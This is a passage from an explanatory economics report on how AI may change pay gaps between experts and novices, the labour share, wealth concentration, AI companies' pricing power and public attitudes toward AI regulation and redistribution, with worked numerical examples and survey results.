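The table below applies their formulas to an economy where people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Each worker attempts one problem a day, a solved problem is worth $100, and a request for help takes half a day. The weaker AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and the stronger one 85 percent.

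| | Daily pay of least knowledgeable | Daily pay of most knowledgeable | Average pay | 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36 | $158 | $69 | 2.8 |
| Weaker AI, advice only | $43 | $156 | $70 | 2.6 |
| Weaker AI, works alone | $27 | $200 | $76 | 5.6 |
| Stronger AI, advice only | $85 | $124 | $87 | 1.1 |
| Stronger AI, works alone | $43 | $200 | $71 | 2.2 |

Without AI, a worker who can solve no problems alone gets help from a solver who knows the answer 76 percent of the time. The solver can support two such workers, who together bring in about $153 a day. The solver takes $81, and the workers get $36 each. The weaker AI gives worse advice than this solver, but it costs almost nothing because there are computers to spare, so the worker keeps all $43 that the advice brings in.

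When the same AI can work alone, an agent costs $42.50 a day, because that is what it could earn on its own, while a person who could solve as many problems used to cost $58. The best solvers therefore switch to supervising agents, and the least skilled worker has to rely on someone who can solve only 53 percent of problems. Two workers now bring in $107, their solver takes half, and each worker gets $27.

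The best expert gains from the cheap help. She can support about 3.5 agents, and her answers raise each agent's output from $42.50 to $100, so she earns $200. With this AI, the most knowledgeable people, about 39 percent of the total, earn more than before, and everyone else earns less.

As an adviser, the stronger AI nearly eliminates the wage gap and cuts the best expert's pay to $124, because far fewer people need a human solver. If it can work alone, the best expert still earns $200. She can supervise 13 agents instead of 3.5, but she adds only $15 to what each one produces. People at the bottom also do better than they would without AI, since they can hire the AI as a solver. Fairly knowledgeable people, between about the 63rd and 95th percentiles, do worse. The 90–10 ratio is lower than without AI even though the very best people earn more, which is a reason not to judge the case for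 superstar experts by that ratio alone.

Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always higher when AI can work alone, because restricting it to advice leaves some computers idle. A rule that allowed AI only to advise would therefore narrow the wage gap and reduce output. But workers don't necessarily receive the extra output from letting AI work alone. With the stronger AI, average pay is $87 if the AI only advises and $71 if it works alone, because owners of computing power can charge for that power in the second case.

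In this example, the 90–10 ratio first rises and then falls as autonomous AI improves. Benzell and Myers find that in many of their cases it first falls and then rises, probably because their AI remains a tool that does part of each person's job. The order could also differ between countries. Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI might match the knowledge of a routine worker in a country with a highly educated workforce and that of a solver elsewhere.

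### How well the model fits

The model could explain why the experiments and the hiring data seem to conflict. The experiments mostly tested AI that advises workers, while the hiring data cover firms that can also hand whole tasks to AI. Young people's employment has fallen most in jobs where people use AI that way. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job ads by Berger and colleagues, who found fewer ads for entry-level office jobs and more for executives after ChatGPT came out. They also cite an account of investment banks in which junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI took over some of the analysts' work. The account is only anecdotal, but it matches the prediction that the best problem solvers work less with the least skilled workers.

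The model matches American payroll records less closely on pay. Everybody in the model has a job, so all the harm to beginners comes through lower wages, but in the records the harm appears mainly in hiring, and base pay has hardly changed.

### Can one expert supervise many agents?

The expert's $200 also depends on agents detecting when they can't solve a problem. Real systems often fail to do this. GPT-4, for example, helped BCG consultants write persuasive recommendations for the wrong brand. If the expert has to check every problem, and each check takes half a day, she can supervise only two of the weaker agents and earns $115, less than the $158 she earned without AI.

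Supervising the weaker agents would be better than her old job only if each check took less than about 36 percent of a day. With the stronger agents, a check would have to take less than a tenth of a day, because she would find fewer mistakes to correct. One person can therefore supervise more agents only if checking is quick and the AI is capable. Programmers already face this limit, since reviewing and releasing software have not kept up with writing it.

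Better AI can also make human time more valuable by filtering out problems that people can't solve. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) drop the assumption that knowledge lies on a single scale, so people and AI can each solve problems the other can't. For instance, an AI might pass on 50 of every 100 problems to a person who can solve 20 of them, so she succeeds 40 percent of the time. A better version solves 5 of those 20 itself, along with 20 of the 30 that neither could solve before. She now gets 25 problems and can solve 15, so her success rate rises to 60 percent. Fewer of every 100 problems reach her, but an hour of her time produces more, provided there are enough new problems to fill her day.

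Her time would instead lose value if the AI mostly learned to solve the problems she was good at. It would always lose value if she could already build on the AI's partial solutions, because the two of them could have solved all of those problems together. Everyone in this model has the same knowledge, so the model gives a reason to expect higher pay for human work in general but little evidence about the gap between experts and others.

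### When the remaining task is a bottleneck

Experts could also earn more without supervising anybody. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the rest. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on those that remain.

This example follows the explanation in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the Substack writer aleximas. A worker divides eight hours equally among a job's four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality 2, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64. If the machine did its tasks at quality 1, half the worker's original quality, output would still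 be 16.

That makes human work more valuable, but it doesn't automatically raise the premium for the best people. Without the machine, an expert who does every task 25 percent better than the ordinary worker in the same time produces 39, while the ordinary worker produces 16. With it, they produce 100 and 64. The difference grows from 23 to 36, but the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.6, because the machine does two tasks equally well for both of them. The ratio would stay the same if the expert's whole advantage lay in the two remaining tasks, and it would rise if the ordinary worker were better at the automated ones.

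So bottlenecks widen pay gaps only under some further condition, most plausibly that few people can do the remaining task at all. Experienced litigators gain if the work left to lawyers is planning difficult cases, but they may not if it is reassuring clients, which many more people could do.

Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Production depends on "weak links", and whoever supplies the scarcest one earns a high return. For example, computers have become vastly more powerful since the 1970s, but people still have to decide what to calculate. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 percent (reported in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

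However, the scarce input could be land, energy or a plumber's time rather than expertise. If AI did all cognitive work, physical work would be a more likely bottleneck than legal or financial advice, and the wage gap between office and manual workers could narrow.

Jones uses radiologists as an example of workers whose pay can rise when AI automates three quarters of their tasks, and Uber drivers as an example of workers who lose because AI can do their whole job. But radiologists' wages have grown more slowly than the American average, which weakens the first example.

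High pay at a bottleneck also gives firms a reason to automate it. aleximas notes that automating one of a worker's 20 tasks leaves the worker on the payroll, while automating the last remaining task saves the whole salary. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. The employer then has a better alternative to keeping the worker, even though the worker may contribute more than ever.

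### One expert, many customers

AI might also let the best experts serve far more customers directly. For example, ten tax advisers might each have time for 100 clients. If the best one saves each client $1,100 and the others save them $1,000, she can charge $100 more per client and earn an extra $10,000 a year. If AI lets her serve 1,000 clients, she can take the whole market. She would then earn an extra $100,000 a year, and the other nine may have no clients. Economists call this a superstar market, and recording had a similar effect for singers.

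The best adviser can earn more this way only if clients can tell who is best and her advantage survives when AI does most of the work. If all ten advisers use the same AI and it finds the same savings, none of them is best. Each could serve the whole market, so competition would drive down everyone's fees.

Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI could dilute the value of many people's expertise while amplifying that of a few, or it could let more people into exclusive occupations. They expect some of each. For now, the superstar argument rests mostly on theory. It seems most plausible where reputation matters and the expert's own contribution is easy to recognise, as with a famous architect, and least plausible for standard advice.

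### How long will expert judgment stay scarce?

All these routes to higher pay at the top require AI to be good enough to do much of the work but not good enough to replace the expert. Results on the Remote Labor Index give some idea of how quickly that can change. The index, introduced in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best published result, and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

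The index is closer to a test of autonomous work than of advice, because the agent has to deliver a finished product. The 41 percent figure is not the share of jobs AI can do, because freelance projects are not a representative sample of work and someone has already decided what each project should produce. The agent also still fails more often than not, so a business using it would need a person to notice the failures.

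If the score were a fair guide to what AI can do across the economy, today's best agents would resemble the weaker AI in the worked example, which raises the 90–10 ratio most when it works alone. That comparison is loose, and the speed of improvement matters more. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes it risky to assume that any particular kind of expert judgment will stay scarce for a whole career.

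Some economists still expect the last bottlenecks to hold for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model to American economic history and find that growth explodes only once machines can do the last bottleneck tasks. Even if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, that would not happen until around 2060. One input, which they call a "heroic measurement", comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year. Past automation may also be a poor guide if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

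### When AI can do nearly everything

In the worked example, the best expert earns $200 however good the autonomous AI is, as long as she can solve some problems it can't. Once it can solve every problem, she is interchangeable with an agent and earns $100, less than she did without AI. The least knowledgeable person earns $50. The expert's pay drops suddenly because the model is simple, and a real decline would probably be more gradual.

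Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work. Computing power is the scarce resource in this economy. AI takes over all the work essential for growth, while people may keep some of the rest. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be worth automating, because computing power will have more important uses.

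For skills that AI also supplies, pay moves towards the cost of replacing them:

hourly wage = computing power needed to do an hour of the person's work × value of that computing power elsewhere

In a made-up example, AI needs three units of computing power to do an hour of a top lawyer's work and two to do an hour of a junior lawyer's. If a unit is worth $20, the top lawyer earns $60 an hour and the junior earns $40. The top lawyer may once have earned ten times as much as the junior, because few people were as good. Now anyone can buy advice of the same quality from AI, so the top lawyer earns only 50 percent more. If a robot needs six units to do an hour of plumbing, a plumber earns $120 an hour. Experts can still earn a premium in this economy, but only if their expertise takes a lot of computing power to reproduce.

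Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, even as the labour share falls towards zero. Korinek and Suh (2024) are less optimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity and model a race between automation, which moves up the ranking, and investment in capital, which makes the remaining human work more productive. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if AI reaches the most complex task that people can do.

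Korinek and Suh find that wages could fall even before that point if automation outpaces investment, leaving too many workers for the remaining tasks and capital. In scenarios where AI becomes this capable within 5 or 20 years, output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. These results are about wages in general, but experts would have little protection, because AI would by then be able to do complex tasks, including theirs.

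## Owners of capital and people who live on wages

If AI could do nearly all work, most income would go to the people who own it. A smaller shift from wages to profits could begin long before that, and it could widen gaps in total income even while wage gaps shrink. Here is an invented economy of ten people, in which one of the senior workers also owns all the capital:

| | Before AI | After AI |
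|---|---|---|
| Wage of each of five juniors | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Wage of each of five seniors | $80,000 | $75,000 |
| Income from capital | $400,000 | $575,000 |
| Senior wage ÷ junior wage | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 60% | 52% |
| Owner's total income | $480,000 | $650,000 |
| Owner's income ÷ junior's income | 12 | 13 |

AI helps junior workers catch up with senior ones, which narrows the wage gap between them. But $175,000 of the $200,000 in extra output goes to the owner of the capital, so the income gap between the owner and all the workers widens.

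This result depends on who owns the capital. If all ten people owned equal shares of it, a senior's total income would fall from 1.5 times a junior's to 1.2 times. Real ownership lies between these cases, but it is very unequal. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, writes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the richest tenth of American households own 59 percent of household wealth and the bottom half own less than 3 percent.

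### How automation makes fortunes grow faster

When income shifts from labour to capital, inequality rises because rich people own more capital, but this direct effect is small. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, calculate that in 1980 the top 1 percent of Americans received about 15 percent of capital income and 8 percent of labour income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would therefore have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 points. Their actual share rose from 10 to 20 percent between 1980 and 2012.

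Moll and colleagues argue that automation has a larger effect through the return to wealth, which is what each dollar of savings earns in a year. Their argument has three steps:

1. Machines and software take over tasks from people, so firms want more capital for each worker.
2. The supply of capital doesn't grow enough to meet this demand, because fortunes keep breaking up. Heirs spend them, for example, or businesses fail. The return to wealth therefore stays higher.
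3. Families whose fortunes survive reinvest at the higher return and get further ahead each year.

In standard growth models, people keep saving until the return falls back to its old level, and workers eventually receive the whole gain in productivity. In the simplest version of Moll and colleagues' model, the return depends permanently on how much of national income goes to capital:

return to wealth = ρ + σ × p × capital share

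Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, σ measures how reluctant they are to postpone spending, and p is the yearly chance that a family loses its fortune. The capital share is the share of income left for owners after replacing worn-out equipment. A fortune that is not lost grows by p × capital share a year. If p is 4.5 percent and the capital share rises from 20 to 30 percent, that growth rate rises from 0.9 to 1.35 percent, while the average family's wealth stays constant.

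In one example, Moll and colleagues raise capital's share of income before depreciation from 34.5 to 43 percent, as happened in the United States between 1980 and 2014. The return to wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. Someone who invested $1 million and reinvested everything for 40 years would end up with $12.4 million at the old return and $16.1 million at the new one.

Output rises by 11 percent in this example, yet average wages end up about 1 percent lower. This can happen because workers and owners have to divide the gain:

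productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of using capital

Suppose productivity rises by 2.5 percent, owners of capital receive 35 percent of income, and the cost of using capital rises by 10 percent. The extra payments to owners then equal 3.5 percent of income, which is more than the entire productivity gain, so wages have to fall by about 1.5 percent.

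In a fuller version of the model that includes risky investments, automation raises a measure of inequality among top incomes from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the increase that other economists have estimated for the United States. If all incomes followed the model's pattern for top incomes, the top 1 percent's share of income would rise from 12 to 20 percent.

Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation to match the fall in the labour share, so these results show how much automation could explain if it caused the entire fall. They also find that higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would affect top incomes in the same way. In support of their theory, returns on American business capital rose by about one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, even though interest rates on safe assets fell.

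### Wages and wealth in Britain

Moll and colleagues studied older technology that replaced routine work. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, adapts the model to AI and applies it to Britain.

In survey data on 28,588 employees from 2016 to 2020, roughly 60 percent of people around the 90th percentile of income worked in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent around the 10th percentile. Earlier automation, by contrast, mostly affected lower-paid people. Well-paid people also own the most wealth and keep more of it in assets such as company shares, so AI could cut their wages while raising their income from investments.

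The table shows changes in the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything:

| | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.1 | +6.9 | +5.5 points | +10% |
| AI replaces workers' tasks | −1.7 | +7.2 | +5.5 points | +11% |
| AI also helps some workers, mostly the better paid | −0.2 | +7.2 | +5.5 points | +11% |
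| AI replaces tasks and firms choose how much to adopt | −3.9 | +13.7 | +10.2 points | +21% |

Wealth inequality rises in every case, while the effect on wages depends on which workers the technology replaces. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more money. Wage gaps then narrow further, but the rise in wealth inequality almost doubles.

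The directions of these estimated effects are more reliable than their sizes. In the first two AI cases, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise the capital share as much as earlier automation did. In the third, they assume that the cost of adopting AI will fall by 80 percent, as the price of industrial robots did. In the model, workers can't change occupation and AI creates no new kinds of work.

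In Rockall and colleagues' model, the wage gap narrows because well-paid occupations lose tasks to AI. They treat everyone in an occupation as equally exposed, so the model leaves out the effect seen in the experiments, where novices catch up with experts in the same job. If novices do catch up and their pay does too, wage gaps could narrow more than the table shows.

Rockall and colleagues also test a 15 percent tax on capital. After the government pays out the revenue, the wage Gini is 3.4 points lower and the wealth Gini 3.7 points lower, but output falls by 27 percent and average wages by 12 percent. The output loss is larger than the 21 percent gain from AI, which suggests that the tax also makes firms use less of other kinds of capital. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a narrower tax, such as one on unusually high AI profits.

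### Will a few AI companies collect the gains?

The owners who gain might be a much smaller group than people with savings. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, notes that factories bought their own electrical machinery, whereas many businesses now get AI from a few outside companies. Those companies could become "toll roads" for the whole economy. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, describe a similar scenario in which a few corporations or countries monopolise the wealth from AI.

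A company can charge a high toll only if its customers have no good way around it. The most it can charge is roughly:

highest price = extra value over the next-best model + price of that model + cost of switching

Suppose the best AI model saves a law firm $100,000 a year and a rival model costs $5,000. With these invented numbers, the best model's owner could charge:

| Savings with the rival model | Cost of switching | Highest price for the best model |
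|---|---|---|
| No rival exists | – | $100,000 |
| $80,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| $95,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | none | $5,000 |

A firm can switch AI providers cheaply if it can send the same request to another model and get an equally good answer, but switching is expensive if it has built its software around one model, trained its staff to use it and stored years of records with the provider.

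Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for AI companies to keep prices high. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing power. An open-weight model can hold prices down even if it isn't the best available. If it can already review a standard contract without mistakes, a law firm has no reason to pay more for a more capable model to do that job.

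The leading companies may still stay ahead. Barr cites work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on why AI might favour large firms, which is that more data and computing power produce better models. AI also speeds up AI research, so a company with the best model may build the next one sooner. If that advantage keeps growing, rivals could be permanently behind on the most valuable work. Barr presents this as one scenario, and cheap AI that everyone can use as another.

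AI companies could charge high prices for using their best models on difficult research or engineering, while routine office work becomes very cheap. But high prices don't guarantee high profits, because these companies have to keep spending on new models to stay ahead.

Competition between AI companies would not necessarily protect workers. In Moll and colleagues' simplest model, owners of capital gain at workers' expense even though every market is competitive. If AI models become cheap, the profits may go to the owners of chips, data centres or the businesses that use AI. Employers who can hold down wages could also keep more of the gain.

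Some of those profits would reach ordinary savers, because the giant technology firms that invest most in AI have many shareholders, including pension funds. But a pension fund's gains reach its members only if their pensions depend on investment returns. Rockall and colleagues treat pensions that promise a fixed income as safe assets, because their holders gain nothing directly when shares rise. Barr's wealth figures cover all kinds of assets, including homes, so they probably understate how unequal share ownership is.

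### Firms with assets that AI can't supply

The gains could also go to firms that use AI, if they own something scarce that makes it more valuable. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, argue that this could happen precisely because AI narrows the gap between workers. In their model, AI gives every worker the same first draft, and each worker then improves it:

output = worker's own contribution + AI's contribution

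If a weak worker produces 4 units and a strong one 8, the strong worker produces twice as much. If AI adds 8 units to each, they produce 12 and 16, and the strong worker produces only a third more. Skill then matters less to the employer, and assets such as private data, computing systems and an established customer base matter more. Chen and Meng argue that ownership of these assets is much more concentrated than skill.

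Suppose two insurers employ equally skilled claims handlers and give them the same AI model, but one has 30 years of detailed claims records and the other is new. With those records, the older insurer's AI can spot fraud that the new firm misses, which earns the older insurer an extra $20,000 a year per handler. If it passes on 30 percent of that in wages, its handlers earn $6,000 more than equally good handlers at the new firm. AI can therefore widen the wage gap between firms even if it narrows the gap between strong and weak handlers within each firm.

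Sharing profits with workers raises the labour share, but it can also widen wage gaps because only workers at the successful firms benefit. A trial inside one company can't detect this widening between firms.

In Chen and Meng's model, overall inequality can rise or fall, depending mainly on whether firms keep the best AI to themselves or everyone can buy it cheaply, and on how much profit firms share. The model does not predict which outcome is more likely. When Chen and Meng fit it to data, the direction depends heavily on a target they supply for the change in inequality. They describe their contribution as a mechanism and "not a verdict".

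Some evidence suggests that large firms gain more from AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises research in which firms that invested in AI had higher sales and employment, with the growth concentrated among larger firms. It also cites a 2023 study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that investors placed a higher value on firms more exposed to generative AI. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and larger firms may have grown faster for other reasons.

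### The American labour share

The US labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). If the share were still 60 percent, workers would receive about 14 percent more pay from the same output.

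Workers' share of income is also at a low by another measure. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income.

American wages have become somewhat more equal since 2015 while the labour share has fallen, as in the ten-person example. AI is unlikely to have caused most of this, because both changes began years before ChatGPT. The labour share began its long decline in 2001, Barr said in a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

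Economists disagree about the causes of that decline. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income. The last can lower the measured share without making workers poorer, for instance when a business owner takes money as profit instead of salary.

The recent fall is harder to explain, and there is still no good estimate of how much AI contributed to it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Barr said in July that there was little evidence of AI displacing workers across the whole economy. AI could still have lowered the labour share by raising profits at companies that sell chips and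 computing power. To measure its effect, economists would need to show that the labour share fell faster in industries that adopted AI, and that the difference appeared only after they adopted it.

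## What voters want when AI changes who earns what

Taxes, labour laws and public ownership can all change how much of the gain from AI goes to workers and how much to owners. Whether elected governments use them depends partly on what voters want. Surveys often ask about "regulating AI", which can mean at least three things:

- Safety rules try to stop AI from causing harm. For example, a company might have to let outsiders test a new model before releasing it.
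- Job protection slows the replacement of people by machines, for example through a tax on firms that automate.
- Redistribution shares the gains through benefits, publicly funded training or a public stake in AI companies.

People can want one of these without the others. A nurse might want strict tests for medical AI but not care about taxing AI companies, while an illustrator who has lost clients to AI might care only about the tax. Some policies serve two purposes. A tax on automation raises money that governments could redistribute, but it counts as job protection here because it makes replacing people more expensive.

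### Safety rules are popular across the pay scale

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

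Older, more educated and higher-income people were more supportive, as were people who saw AI as a risk. Left-right ideology, trust in government and occupation made no clear difference. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret the result for occupation as a sign that people in all kinds of jobs worry about losing work to AI. But they used only four occupational categories, which are so broad that a translator and a surgeon can fall into the same one, so the result doesn't show that working in a job exposed to AI makes no difference.

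The question also didn't say what the regulation would do. To find out what people wanted from it, Lundgren and Tallberg showed everyone nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

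Respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (roughly 56 percent of the time versus 44 percent). These figures understate the preference because in about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. In the workplace questions, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms.

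Elites, defined as highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs, preferred safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. Educated and better-paid people were also the keenest on regulation. These findings are compatible, since someone can want regulation mainly because clear rules would help the industry grow. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the comparisons by education, income, occupation or elite status in advance, so these results are more tentative than the overall preference for safety.

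American support for specific safety rules is even broader. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 and reported the results in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). It found that 89 percent wanted AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89 percent wanted independent reviews of those systems, and 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky system. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most four percentage points on each.

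Agreeing with a pollster takes much less effort than campaigning, however. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings about human extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. Opinion may also be less settled than the high percentages suggest. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits.

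Using AI may make people want fewer limits on it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, though most rarely used them. A random half did three short office tasks with ChatGPT, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and the rest did them without it. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

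### Protecting jobs from AI

People worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment and a cause of rising inequality, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

Two experiments tested whether feeling threatened makes people want to slow AI down. Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. Anelli and colleagues' study is unpublished, and Battiston and colleagues don't report whether support rose or fell, or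 by how much.

Battiston and colleagues used political messages instead. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, or to read nothing. The pessimistic politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers.

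In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. These were the effects of each message, in percentage points:

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear effect |

People who read the pessimistic message were also more likely to support a tax on robots than those who read the optimistic one. They did not become more worried about their own jobs, so they seem to have been thinking about workers in general.

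The last row is the basis for Battiston and colleagues' claim that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. After the messages, people could support a petition that promoted AI, one that protected workers from it, or one that did both. The optimistic and balanced messages made people less willing to sign any of them. The pessimistic message made people want more intervention but didn't make them more or less willing to sign, so the evidence does not suggest that warning people about their jobs puts them off politics.

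One explanation is that the messages mostly weakened what people already believed. The pessimistic message raised concern about jobs mainly among people who had started out optimistic, which brought their views closer to everyone else's but may not have led them to campaign. Stated willingness is also a poor guide to action. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent signed one on the petition website.

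The messages' effects on policy views had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later. A three-paragraph statement from an invented politician is a weak test of what a real campaign could do. The surveys also ended well before the 2026 US elections, in which candidates of both parties talked about AI and jobs.

Other research suggests that fear of job losses can put people off politics. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that the more people see AI as destroying jobs, the less satisfied they are with democracy and the less they take part in debates about future technology. This doesn't necessarily contradict the petition result, because clicking on a petition takes much less effort than joining a debate.

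### Sharing the gains

It is less clear whether a sense of threat increases support for redistribution. Anelli and colleagues found no effect, and Battiston and colleagues describe their findings inconsistently. They report in their results that all three messages slightly raised support for a group of policies that included minimum wages, a universal income and higher unemployment benefits, but write in their discussion that the messages did not increase demand for redistribution.

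The effect was small and varied by country. The pessimistic message raised support for redistribution by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and 2.7 points in Italy, but barely changed it in Germany. In Italy, the optimistic message raised it more, by 4.1 points. If good news about AI raises support as much as bad news does, people may simply be responding to being asked to think about AI and the economy, and probably not to fear of losing work.

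In the British experiment, people who had used ChatGPT became more supportive of social policy without feeling more at risk themselves. Support rose most clearly for government-funded training, while the increases for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs were only borderline significant. People who had used ChatGPT also placed themselves further to the left, but this may be partly because Haslberger and colleagues asked about political orientation after the questions on social policy. People who had just backed more government help may have described themselves as left-wing to be consistent.

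Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who used ChatGPT expected to benefit personally but worried about those who might not. The ChatGPT users were more likely than the control group to say that people like them would benefit from AI, which gives this explanation some support, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Using ChatGPT raised support for training among men but not among women. Among people who had not used ChatGPT, those without a university degree were less supportive of benefits, jobs and training than graduates were, but this gap was not detectable among people who had used it. Haslberger and colleagues call this suggestive because the sample was small.

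By contrast, Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds from surveys and an experiment in Western Europe that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution, left-wing parties and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. He argues that many of them expect AI to raise their productivity and therefore their pay, without putting their jobs at much greater risk, so they have more to lose from higher taxes and see little need for extra protection.

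This depends on what workers expect, and there is little sign so far that AI has raised their pay. In Denmark, nearly all chatbot users said the tools had not affected their earnings. In American knowledge industries, pay seems to have grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. If exposed workers come to believe that AI is holding down their pay, Lall's argument implies that their opposition to redistribution should weaken.

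### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Redistribution doesn't have to come from taxes on wages. Verasight also asked about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of the sample saw a version of the question that named Sanders:

| | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
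| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Support was similar across education and income levels, and highest among 18- to 29-year-olds, at 81 percent. When Sanders's name was left out, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents were in favour.

The poll's margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample, so it is about 4 points for each half. The overall 5-point drop when the question named Sanders could be due to chance. The 11-point drop among Republicans suggests that party loyalty matters, though it comes from a smaller group.

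These numbers show that the idea appeals to many people, but not that they would insist on it. Most people have probably never had to think about such a fund, and support might fall once opponents argued that it would drive investors away. It is also unclear whether people like the idea of owning AI companies or simply dislike the companies. Only 9 percent of people in the same poll believed AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

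Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a more gradual version in 2021, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and every adult would receive cash and stock. At that rate, transferring half of a company's stock would take about 28 years. The poll didn't ask about Altman's plan, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer a slower transfer.

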